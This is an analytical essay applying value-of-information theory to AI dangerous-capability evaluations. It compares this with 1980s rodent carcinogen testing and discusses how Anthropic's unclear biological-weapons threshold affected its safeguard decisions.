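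The survey is worth more to a risk-averse company, about $1.26 million with Bickel's figures. Such a company finds the well less attractive before the survey, so it is closer to being indifferent about drilling.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that if two evaluations regulators might require provide nearly the same informational value, only the less burdensome one should count as necessary. It adds that no single metric can make this comparison, because evaluations provide several kinds of information. For one safeguard decision with known costs, the value of information can serve as that metric, but it depends on the prior as well as the test. By the same formula, with s = 1, a test with an error of 2 is worth 63% as much as a test with an error of 1 when the best guess is on the line, but only 8% as much when the best guess is one standard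 deviation away from it. How well one test can substitute for another therefore depends on the AI model being tested.

### Distance counts relative to uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator can test one of two domains. In cybersecurity, the expected score is exactly at the threshold, and earlier tests have reduced the standard deviation to 0.2. In biology, the expected score is two points below the threshold, but nobody has tested anything similar and the standard deviation is 2. A perfect test is worth 0.2 × 0.399 = 0.08 in cybersecurity and 2 × 0.083 = 0.17 in biology. The evaluator should test biology, even though its expected score is further from the threshold.

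The gap between the two domains is wider when the test has measurement error. If the error is one point in both domains, the test is worth 0.016 in cybersecurity and 0.118 in biology. In cybersecurity, the tester already knows the score more precisely than the test can measure it, so the result barely changes the estimate.

Testing whichever capability is "nearest the threshold" can therefore be the wrong choice. The decision in cybersecurity is as close as it could be, but a mistake there would do little harm because the true score is almost certainly within half a point of the threshold. A better rule is to test where the developer stands to lose the most by acting on its current best guess.

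In this calculation, more uncertainty always makes a test more valuable if the best guess stays the same. Bickel notes that this isn't true of every decision. In the yes-or-no example, uncertainty was greatest at a prior of 50%, yet the 90%/80% test was worth nothing there. A single probability determines both the best guess and the uncertainty about it, but with a score the two can vary separately.

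The expected score and its standard deviation often change together. Keisler (2004), in *Comparative static analysis of information value in a canonical decision problem*, derives conditions under which perfect information becomes more valuable when the mean and the standard deviation both change steadily with some third quantity. For AI testing, that quantity could be the time since the last test. Suppose a developer's last test put its models three points below the line with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each month of development adds half a point to the expected score and a quarter of a point to the standard deviation. A perfect test is worth 0.0085 after two months, 0.23 after four and 0.80 after six, when the expected score reaches the line. After eight months it is still worth 0.58, because the growing uncertainty partly offsets the growing distance from the line. A developer that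 retests every two months, for example, would gain almost nothing from its first retest.

### When the stakes are unequal

So far, a point of error has caused the same loss on both sides of the line. If missing a danger is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, a test is worth most when the developer's best guess is below the line. Suppose each point above the line causes a loss of 20 units when safeguards are missing, while each point below it still causes a loss of 1 unit when the developer adds safeguards. The developer is then indifferent between adding safeguards and going without them when its best guess is 1.16 standard deviations below the line. A perfect test is worth 1.22s there, compared with 0.40s when the best guess is on the line, where the developer would add safeguards even without the test.

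The peak's distance from the line depends on the standard deviation, s. With a standard deviation of half a point, the developer should start adding safeguards when the expected score is about 0.6 points below the line. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it should start 2.3 points below. A developer that knows less about its AI model should start adding safeguards at a lower expected score, and a test is also most useful at a lower score.

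A test's value also depends on the stakes in its domain. If all the potential losses in one domain are k times as large as in another, every test there is worth k times as much. For a perfect test to be worth as much in a domain one standard deviation from its threshold as in one at its threshold with the same uncertainty, the stakes must be about five times as high. At two standard deviations they must be 47 times as high, and at three more than 1,000 times. With the noisier test in the table, a domain two standard deviations away would need stakes almost 600 times as high. Differences of a few times in the severity of harm can therefore change the ranking of domains close to their thresholds, but they can rarely make up for a domain being far from its threshold.

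When a developer's biology and cybersecurity teams each estimate the value of their own tests, the developer has to add and compare the estimates, and the choice of units can matter. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the increase in expected utility from information with the most the decision-maker would pay for it. It proves that these two measures are guaranteed to rank tests from different decisions in the same order only if the organization is risk-neutral. In one example, a moderately risk-averse organization would pay more for information in its second department, although the gain in utility is larger in the first. A company that weighs large losses more heavily should therefore have its teams report what they would pay.

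### Several thresholds

Many safety policies have more than one line on the same scale, like OpenAI's High and Critical levels. Suppose a first package of safeguards becomes worthwhile at T₁ and a second at T₂, and that the costs of mistakes about each package simply add up. The value of a perfect test is then the sum of two terms of the same form:

value = s × L(distance to T₁ / s) + s × L(distance to T₂ / s)

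With the High and Critical lines four points apart and s = 1, a perfect test is worth 0.40 at either line but only 0.017 halfway between them. A tester who is confident that a model is well past High and well short of Critical has little to gain from another test. With s = 4, the test is worth 1.93 at either line and 1.58 halfway between them, a much smaller drop. A very uncertain tester can't tell which side of either line the model is on, so a test helps with both decisions.

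Health economists see the same peaks, though they usually keep the prior fixed and vary the threshold, which is how much a health system will pay for a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). They recalculate the value of perfect information at each price. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* compared usual care with two kinds of remote support. For the most severely ill patients, the value of perfect information peaked at about €10,000 and €45,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the two prices at which the best option changed.

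The chance of choosing wrongly is a poor guide to where these peaks are. *Intensive Case Finding and Isoniazid Preventative Therapy in HIV Infected Individuals* compared strategies against tuberculosis in Africa. At a price of $7,800, the strategy with the best expected result had only an 18% chance of actually being the best. But the value of perfect information peaked at about $24,400, where the preferred strategy changed. When several options are almost equally good, a person can be very likely to miss the best one but lose little by doing so. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick show in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions* that the value of perfect information can rise while the probability of a wrong decision falls.

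The simple sum no longer works with three options whose costs don't separate so neatly. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) derives an exact formula for this case and applies it to a trial of single, double and triple inhaler treatment for chronic lung disease. With a year of healthy life valued at $50,000, triple treatment looked $2,668 worse per patient than single treatment, with a standard deviation of $4,645. The difference is 0.57 standard deviations from zero, and the two-option formula values perfect information at about $820 per patient. With double treatment included, Lee and colleagues obtained $1,019, and resampling the trial data gave $976. They warn that their formula can mislead when the uncertainty doesn't follow a bell curve.

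### Why a small test can be worth almost nothing

A small test provides more than a proportionate share of a larger test's value near the decision threshold, but it can provide almost none away from it.

Suppose a capability test consists of separate tasks, each measuring the score with an error six times the prior's standard deviation. Averaging over n tasks reduces the error to 6/√n. With s = 1, the test is worth:

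| Number of tasks | Best guess on the line | Best guess one standard deviation away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | less than 0.000001 |
| 9 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| 36 | 0.282 | 0.025 |
| 72 | 0.326 | 0.044 |
| 144 | 0.357 | 0.059 |
| No limit | 0.399 | 0.083 |

When the estimated score is at the decision threshold, the first task is the most valuable and each later one adds less. When the estimate is one standard deviation away, a single task would change the decision only if its result were six standard deviations from the expected one. The second nine tasks then add about four times as much value as the first nine. Returns increase up to 18 tasks and diminish after that.

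If each task costs 0.0005 units, a nine-task test one standard deviation from the threshold costs 0.0045 and is worth 0.002, so it isn't worth running. The best test has about 54 tasks, costs 0.027 and is worth 0.036. A tester who found that nine-task tests never changed a decision would be wrong to conclude that testing was useless.

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derived the formula behind this table for companies that test a change in part of their business before adopting it. In its example, a firm with 1,000 branches expects a change to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a trial in every branch would cost 1% of revenue, the firm should test in 110 branches. At a tenth of that cost it should test in 430, and at five times the cost it shouldn't test at all. By their formula, as testing gets more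 expensive, the best trial size falls to about 37 branches when a full trial costs 3.5% of revenue, and then drops straight to zero.

A conventional power calculation, which picks a sample large enough to detect an effect of a chosen size, gives a sample of 890 branches regardless of cost. At the 1% cost, using that sample and then requiring statistical significance would lose the firm about 0.5% of revenue, while the best plan gains 0.16%.

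Economists call this pattern a nonconcavity in the value of information, after a 1984 result by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. They showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the result to a much wider class of decisions and describes two consequences, that people won't buy small amounts of information and that they will tend to specialize. For safeguard decisions, the main exception is when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options, because even a little information is then worth having, as in the yes-or-no example.

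Evaluators with a limited number of tasks can do better by testing only some domains. Suppose a team can run 72 tasks and has eight separate domains, all one standard deviation from their thresholds. Running nine tasks in each domain is worth 0.016 in total. Running 18 in each of four domains is worth 0.039, 36 in each of two is worth 0.050, and all 72 in one is worth 0.044. The team should therefore test two domains and ignore the other six, even though all eight are alike. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* reports the same paradox for choosing the best of many alternatives. If all eight domains were on their thresholds, the team should instead spread its tasks evenly, because nine in each would be worth 1.43, more than four times as much as 72 in one.

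A small test can also be worth more when combined with someone else's. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* finds that someone who isn't indifferent may buy more information if they expect to receive some free later. In the table, at one standard deviation from the line, nine tasks are worth 0.002 alone but add almost 0.008 to nine tasks that someone else has already promised to run. An outside evaluator with only a few days of access may therefore add more to the developer's own measurement than the size of its test would suggest, provided that the two tests' errors are independent and somebody combines the results.

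Changing what the test measures can also avoid the problem. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) points out that the nonconcavity depends on how one measures the quantity of information. If the decision-maker can choose the most useful information of any given amount, even the first small amount has value and returns never increase.

In the yes-or-no example, the 90%/80% test was worth nothing at a prior of 0.5%. Suppose the tester instead uses a single very hard task that one dangerous model in ten can complete and no harmless model can. The model will almost always fail, and the tester will learn very little. But the task has a 0.05% chance of revealing a danger that would cause a loss of 100 units, so it is worth 0.05. It is worth more than the other test even though it provides only about half as much information as measured by entropy, a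 standard measure of uncertainty that Whitmeyer gives as one option. When a tester is fairly sure that a model is harmless and can do only a little testing, a few tasks that only a dangerous model could pass are better than a small sample of ordinary ones.

### A model of detection rates

Tests of AI models usually understate a capability, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it with better prompting or tools. The formulas above instead treat overstatement and understatement as equally likely. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), an early formal treatment of dangerous capability testing, is built around the tendency to understate.

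They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that evaluators can order their tests by the level of danger each one detects. Tests aimed above the AI model's true level always fail, so there are no false alarms. Tests at or below that level succeed at a certain detection rate, which can vary along the scale. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the detection rate is a constant k, the probability that the estimate is at or below some level y is

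exp[−k × (true level − y)]

The estimate is therefore a lower bound. Once the true level is well above zero, the estimate falls short of it by about 1/k on average, which Bova and colleagues call the bias. They also calculate the lag, the time between an AI model crossing a danger threshold and the tests first revealing it.

In the first illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and the true level rises by one each period. With a high detection rate, the average lag is 0.5 periods. With a rate a quarter as high, the average lag is 1.5 periods, and the tests have a just under 10% chance of never revealing the crossing. Bova and colleagues then make the detection rate collapse above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources for harder tests. The chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 10% with the higher initial rate and 40%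 with the lower one. If the threshold is also above level 6, the chance is above 80% in both cases.

Moving the effort to the harder tests doesn't solve the problem. If evaluators test well only above level 6, they notice the crossing about one period later than they would with even coverage, and they have little idea of the danger before then. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers. Testing only near the current estimate makes the bias grow, because each new test is based on an estimate that is already too low. Evaluators who test only at the threshold don't see the trend toward it and may cut their budgets because nothing seems to be happening.

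This advice is about how well evaluators track danger, not how well developers decide. Bova and colleagues deliberately leave out the harm that a dangerous AI model would do, and their calculations don't include the burden of safeguards or a choice about whether to add them. They count a shorter lag as an improvement even if the developer would already have had safeguards in place. Bias also matters less to a decision than it seems to, because a tester who knows that the estimate is usually two levels too low can add two levels to it. The tester still wouldn't know exactly how far off a particular estimate is.

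With costs added, their model could inform a decision about safeguards. Suppose the indifference point is 4.8%, as in the yes-or-no example, an AI model above level 5 is dangerous, and every level from 0 to 10 is equally likely before testing. If the highest level detected is 4 and the detection rate is 2, there is still a 14% chance that the true level is above 5. That is higher than the indifference point, so the developer should add safeguards. It can leave them off only if the highest detected level is below about 3.5. With a detection rate of 0.5, an AI model that fails every test still has a 7.6% chance of being above level 5. No result could then justify leaving safeguards off, so the test has no value for this decision, however much it reduces the bias.

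Some developers already leave a margin of this kind. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets "alert thresholds" for its early tests. The company intends them to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment, and it may adjust them if progress speeds up. This margin allows for capability growth between tests. The calculation above gives a second reason for a margin, since the test may have missed capabilities the model already has.

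To set that margin, a developer needs to know the detection rate of its tests, but there is little evidence about it. Bova and colleagues concluded that they couldn't work out the rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. They also acknowledge that real tests can produce false alarms and that the share of capabilities a test misses may change as AI models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the framework with alert thresholds for not showing that its testers try as hard as a determined attacker would. A developer could estimate the detection rate by retesting older AI models with today's prompting and tools, and counting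 the dangerous capabilities that the original tests missed.

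## Choosing which chemicals to test for cancer risk

In the 1980s, American regulators faced far more chemicals than they could test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubts Raised on Testing for Carcinogens*, companies in the United States made or processed at least 50,000 chemicals and added about 1,000 a year, and officials estimated that fewer than 10% had been adequately tested. In the standard test, the lifetime rodent bioassay, researchers gave rats and mice high doses of a chemical for about two years, then killed the animals and looked for tumors. One test could cost $1 million, and at that price testing every chemical would have cost about $50 billion.

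The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984) proposed using value of information to choose which chemicals the National Toxicology Program (NTP), the federal program that runs many of these tests, should study. The council compared cigarette smoke, which caused roughly 130,000 cancer deaths a year, with vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical that one assessment linked to about 10 a year. The vinyl chloride estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, while the smoking estimate was probably right to within a factor of three. Although smoking caused far more deaths, another test of cigarette smoke could hardly change anyone's view of it. Another low-dose study of vinyl chloride might be worthwhile, but the council would probably give priority to a first rodent test of a similar chemical that had already caused mutations in the laboratory.

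The council also thought that a system built only on this principle might be impossible to run, because an agency has to reduce many kinds of harm to one number to apply the method rigorously.

### Pricing the two mistakes

In *Nature* in 1988, economist Lester Lave, public health researcher Gilbert Omenn and two colleagues applied the method to the rodent test itself. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, call this work a classic example of the approach. The 1988 model has the same form as the yes-or-no safeguard decision. A chemical either causes cancer in people or doesn't, and the rodent test comes out positive or negative. Wrongly clearing a carcinogen leads to more cancer cases, and wrongly condemning a harmless chemical deprives people of a useful product.

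Lave and colleagues based their estimate of the test's accuracy on the NTP's own results. The results in rats and mice matched for 70% of the chemicals tested. They reasoned that the rodent test would be right about people at most 70% of the time, because people differ from rodents more than rats differ from mice. *3S*, an overview of toxicology, lists an estimate of 70% for both sensitivity and specificity, with a prior of 10% that a chemical is a human carcinogen.

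Take a chemical with that prior and a $1 million test with that accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly restricting a harmless chemical costs society $1 million and wrongly clearing a carcinogen costs $10 million. Without a test, the expected costs are:

leaving the chemical in use: 10% × $10 million = $1 million

restricting it: 90% × $1 million = $0.9 million

The regulator should narrowly prefer to restrict it. With the test, the expected cost of mistakes is

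10% × 30% × $10 million + 90% × 30% × $1 million = $0.57 million

The test is therefore worth $0.33 million, a third of its price. A positive result would raise the probability of cancer risk to 20.6% and a negative one would lower it to 4.5%. The indifference point, 9.1%, lies between them, so the result would determine the decision. The test still isn't worth buying, because the stakes are too low. Even a perfect test would be worth only $0.9 million, which is less than the price of this one.

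If both mistakes cost ten times as much, perhaps because many more people use the chemical, the test is worth $3.3 million and the regulator should buy it. The table shows how the range of priors that justify the test changes with these two costs.

| Cost of restricting a harmless chemical | Cost of clearing a carcinogen | Priors that justify a $1 million test |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | None |
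| $3 million | $30 million | 8.7% to 9.9% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 40% to 60% |
| $10 million | $100 million | 5.5% to 16% |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 4.2% to 19% |

If either mistake, restricting a safe chemical or clearing a carcinogen, costs less than $2.5 million, the test is not worth its price, however likely the chemical is to be a carcinogen. If that probability is 10% and wrongful restriction costs $10 million, the test is worth its price only when clearing a carcinogen costs about 5 to 18 times as much as wrongful restriction. Below that range, the regulator should leave the chemical in use without testing it, and above it, the regulator should restrict the chemical immediately.

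Lave and colleagues concluded that rodent tests were "rarely the best approach" to classifying a chemical as a human carcinogen, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Rat Studies' Value Doubted*. They recommended short-term laboratory tests for most chemicals instead.

### Cheaper tests instead, or first

In a short-term test, researchers expose cells to a chemical and check for damage to their genetic material. Omenn and Lave (1986) argued in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity* that the latest of these tests were accurate enough to screen the many chemicals that nobody had properly tested. By 1988, about 100 short-term tests existed.

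A cheap test can be a better purchase than a much more accurate one. Suppose a set of laboratory tests costs $50,000 and correctly classifies only 60% of carcinogens and 60% of harmless chemicals. For the first chemical above, it would lower the expected cost of mistakes from $0.9 million to $0.76 million. After subtracting the price of the tests, the net gain would be $90,000, compared with a net loss of $670,000 for the rodent test. With $10 million to spend on such chemicals, an agency could run 10 rodent tests and avoid $3.3 million in mistakes, or test 200 chemicals in the laboratory and avoid $28 million.

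Laboratory tests can also show which chemicals deserve a rodent test. For example, a prior of 3% is too low to justify a rodent test when the two possible mistakes cost $10 million and $100 million. A positive result from a set of laboratory tests with 70% accuracy would raise the probability to 6.7%, which is inside the range in the table. About 31% of such chemicals would test positive and go on to the rodent test, and the rest would need no further testing. This two-step plan is worth about $285,000 per chemical before subtracting the cost of the laboratory tests, assuming that errors in the two kinds of test are independent.

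Evidence from the same period made the advice look less safe. Raymond Tennant, a researcher at the NTP, compared four short-term tests with rodent results and saw no clear advantage in using several at once. None of the tests detected the three most potent carcinogens in the study. Tennant considered the tests highly reliable for chemicals that directly alter genetic material, but of little use for those that cause cancer in other ways. The calculation gives every missed carcinogen the same average cost, so it understates the harm if the misses include the most potent ones.

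### The prediction challenge

The NTP and its parent institute later ran the Carcinogen Prediction Challenge, which collected forecasts of how chemicals would turn out in the rodent test. Omenn, Stuebbe and Lave (1995) reanalyzed the forecasts in *Predictions of rodent carcinogenicity testing results*. They calculated each method's sensitivity and specificity, examined whether it leaned toward false positives or false negatives, and proposed using the value-of-information model to judge the predictions' value to society. They wanted the second round of the challenge to take these considerations into account.

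The kind of errors a method makes can matter more than the number. Suppose one method catches 90% of carcinogens and clears 50% of harmless chemicals, while another catches 50% and clears 90%. If a false alarm costs $1 million and a missed carcinogen costs $10 million, as for the first chemical, the first method is worth nothing at a prior of 5% and $200,000 at a prior of 20%. The second is worth $155,000 at 5% and nothing at 20%. The two methods have the same average accuracy, but an agency should use them on different chemicals.

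The challenge scored methods on how well they predicted rodent results, but the decision is about cancer risk in people. If a method is right about rodent results 80% of the time, rodent results are right about people 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, then the method is right about people only 62% of the time. A method could also lose marks for missing a rodent tumor that has no bearing on people, even though its answer was correct for people.

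### How good were the numbers?

The 70% figure is an inference from one pair of species to another, and it isn't a strict ceiling. If rats and mice were each right about people 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree only 70% of the time. They probably share some mistakes, so 70% agreement would imply an accuracy below 82%. Gold, Manley and Ames point to a different weakness. A chemical that causes tumors in one rodent species does so in a second about 75% of the time, but chance alone would give about 50%, because roughly half of the chemicals tested are positive in each species.

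That high rate of positives is hard to reconcile with the other assumptions. With a prior of 10% and 70% accuracy, 34% of tests should come out positive. *Predicting the Carcinogenicity of Chemicals in Humans from Rodent Bioassay Data* (Goodman and Wilson, 1991) describes 266 adequate tests, of which 51% were positive. The NTP may have chosen suspicious chemicals. But the prior would have to be about 52% to produce that many positives at 70% accuracy, and at a cost ratio of ten to one the agency should then have restricted the chemicals without testing them. If the prior was 10% and the test caught 70% of carcinogens, its specificity must have been about 51%. The test would then be worth $1.6 million for the higher-stakes chemical instead of $3.3 million.

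Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay’s Flaws*, favor the view that false positives are common. Writing for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes animal testing, they counted 259 positive chemicals in more than 500 NTP tests. The NTP later classified only 89 of them as known or probable human carcinogens, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer only 16. But a chemical can lack such a classification because nobody has good evidence about its effects on people, so these counts don't establish the test's specificity.

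Defenders of the rodent test emphasize how rarely it misses human carcinogens. *Long-term chemical carcinogenesis bioassays predict human cancer hazards* states that every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals causes cancer in them too. If sensitivity were 100% and specificity 70%, testing the higher-stakes chemical would be justified at priors from 4% to 86%, compared with 5.5% to 16% in the table. A negative result would then clear even a strongly suspected chemical. But the known human carcinogens may be unusually easy to detect. Goodman and Wilson note that with 50 to 100 animals in a group, a test can miss tumors that occur in fewer than 5% of the animals.

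They object mainly to the yes-or-no label. They think it is more useful to assume that any chemical may cause cancer at some dose and to estimate its potency, meaning how steeply the risk rises with the dose. Rodent tests provide such an estimate, which short-term tests couldn't do in 1991. An agency that can set an exposure limit anywhere on a scale can use this estimate. The 1988 calculation left it out by allowing only two test results and two actions, and so undervalued the rodent test in this respect.

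The costs of the two mistakes are even less certain, because they depend on how many people a chemical reaches, what it would do to them and what would replace it. The National Research Council therefore thought that finding out how many people were exposed might be as important as testing for toxicity. In the table, raising the cost of a missed carcinogen from $100 million to $1 billion lowers the testing range so much that it no longer overlaps the old one.

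### What the agencies did

Regulators kept the rodent test as the deciding test. Jack Moore, then acting deputy administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called it probably the most reliable indicator available other than human data. Almost twenty years later, *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* (Melnick, Thayer and Bucher, 2007) reported that national and international health agencies still treated well-conducted animal studies as evidence of possible cancer risk in people. *The Pebble Remains in the Master’s Hand* (Finkel and Gray, 2021) said that the potential of value-of-information analysis in public health decisions was still untapped.

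The EPA has since used the method. Its *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), a draft for outside review, compares the two-year rodent test and the usual assessment that follows it with a five-day animal study that measures changes in gene activity. The agency estimated that only 15% of the chemicals in American commerce had data from traditional repeated-dose tests. It compared the two approaches in 306 scenarios that varied the exposure, the health effect, the cost of controlling the chemical and other features. For a regulator who weighs health benefits against the cost of control, the five-day study was the better choice in 81% of scenarios, and neither was better in the other 19%.

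Most of the difference comes from the time testing takes, which the 1988 model left out. *Historical perspective of the cancer bioassay* puts the length of a full rodent study at three to six years, and people usually remain exposed during that time.

Suppose the higher-stakes chemical has a prior of 16%, its harms build up evenly over 20 years, and a rodent test takes five years. An instant result would be worth $1.1 million. If the chemical stays in use during the test, five years of exposure add $4 million in expected harm, and later mistakes have an expected cost of $5.5 million. The total, $9.5 million, is $1.1 million more than the cost of restricting the chemical immediately, so the test has negative value even before its price is counted. The EPA often found negative values for the two-year test. The theorem that information can't make a decision worse on average doesn't cover this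 case, because the regulator loses the chance to act while waiting.

Hagiwara and colleagues, whose framework the EPA used, also model a regulator who ignores the cost of control and acts only when confident that the risk exceeds a target. If the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the risk estimate includes the target, this regulator asks for more data and leaves exposure unchanged. If the whole range is below the target, the regulator clears the chemical.

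This rule requires testing for chemicals near the target, but it uses the same margin of confidence regardless of how bad a mistake would be. A chemical with a 4% chance of exceeding the target would pass without a test. If wrongly clearing it would cost $1 billion and wrongly restricting it would cost $10 million, restriction has the lower expected cost once that chance is above about 1%, so a regulator who weighed those costs would restrict the chemical without a test.

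## How an unclear line affected Anthropic's bioweapons tests

The calculations so far assume that the decision-maker knows where the line is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has never known where the line is for biological weapons. It described a threshold in words and ran tests to find out whether a model had reached it. By early 2026 it had several models that might have crossed it.

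### The threshold before May 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to introducing a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a dangerous weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as the next level up. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had wanted the capability thresholds to force it to have safeguards ready before a launch. It had also hoped to use its evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

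The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified evaluations in advance and planned for a sixfold buffer between the company's current models and each threshold. Anthropic dropped this approach in October 2024. According to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold warranted, and the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. Anthropic (2026) also admitted in its list of policy versions that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

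Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic would add safeguards when a test showed that a model had reached a set level. From October 2024, it would add them whenever it could not argue convincingly that a model was still well short of a threshold, so unclear evidence became a reason to add safeguards.

The wording of the biological threshold left much unclear. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the October 2024 version, sets the threshold at a model that can "meaningfully assist" with biological weapons. The current policy sets it at a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Neither version quantifies "meaningfully" or "significantly".

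### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having concluded that the model was over the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for ASL-3 on Opus 4, but it could still rule it out for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it left at ASL-2.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude scored 25% on average, people using Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points) and people using Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points). Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.53, which was below the ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic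 had set for this trial. Every plan contained critical failures. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned Opus 4 over three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

Opus 4 fell slightly short of the trial's own threshold, an uplift of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70%. If the ±13 points are one standard error, there is about a 30% chance that the true average was above 70%. If they are a 95% interval, the chance is about 15%. Both figures leave out the error in the comparison group's score. For Sonnet 4, the chance is below 1% on either reading. In the yes-or-no example, safeguards were worthwhile above a probability of 4.8%. A developer with those costs should protect Opus 4 and leave Sonnet 4 at the baseline, which is what Anthropic did.

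For biological weapons, the indifference point is probably much lower than 4.8%. The *Risk Report* quotes an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. Suppose ASL-3 safeguards cost $100 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work they block, and prevent all the extra danger from the model. They would be worthwhile if the unprotected model raised the yearly chance of a comparable catastrophe by more than about 1 in 160,000. A two-day writing exercise can't rule out a difference that small.

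### The "zone of ambiguity"

After Opus 4, Anthropic used automated tests to judge models' general capabilities, and gave ASL-3 safeguards to every model whose capabilities were similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It did not repeat the uplift trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, and its *Risk Report* relied on the results for Opus 4.

By then, some of the quick tests could no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. On a set of virology questions from SecureBio, human experts scored 22.1%. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model with only baseline safeguards, had already scored 39.7%. When every model passes a test, a pass is equally likely from a dangerous model and a harmless one, so the likelihood ratio is one and the result doesn't change the tester's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

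On February 24, 2026, Anthropic announced a complete rewrite of its policy and acknowledged that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, which left Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but it found those results ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

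The *Risk Report* that accompanied the new policy states that models with ASL-3 safeguards "potentially do meet" the biological threshold. Anthropic gives several reasons for its uncertainty. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people need to turn written instructions into working results. And testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

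Anthropic reported a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. In February it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold either, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so it did not have to settle each time whether a model had crossed the threshold.

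OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI also tightened its controls on Astra before it knew whether the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold. It had an answer within a month because experts could see whether Astra's attacks on real software worked. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds give it a margin, but it still has to decide what evidence would show that a model has passed a critical level.

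An unclear line can affect a test's value differently depending on whether the developer acts on its best guess, adjusts its safeguards by degrees, or treats any doubt as a reason to add them.

### Acting on a best guess of the line

Suppose safeguards become worthwhile at a definite score, but the developer doesn't know where that line is. Its beliefs about the line and about the AI's score follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier model, a mistake causes a loss of one unit for every point between the true score and the true line.

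A developer that learns the model's score but nothing more about the line should compare the score with its best guess of the line. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the possible errors in that guess cancel out, so a perfect test is worth exactly as much as it would be if the line were known to be at the best guess.

Instead of testing the model, the developer could find out where the line is, for example by studying which skills attackers lack and how much help would make up for that lack. It would then compare the true line with its best guess of the model's score. By symmetry, finding the line is worth as much as running the test.

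If the developer learns both, it can compare the true score with the true line. The difference between two independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. With D as the distance between the two best guesses, the value is

value of learning both = √2 × L(D/√2)

where L is the unit normal loss function from the earlier model.

| Distance between the best guesses | Perfect test alone | Clarifying the line alone | Both |
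|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.564 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0086 |

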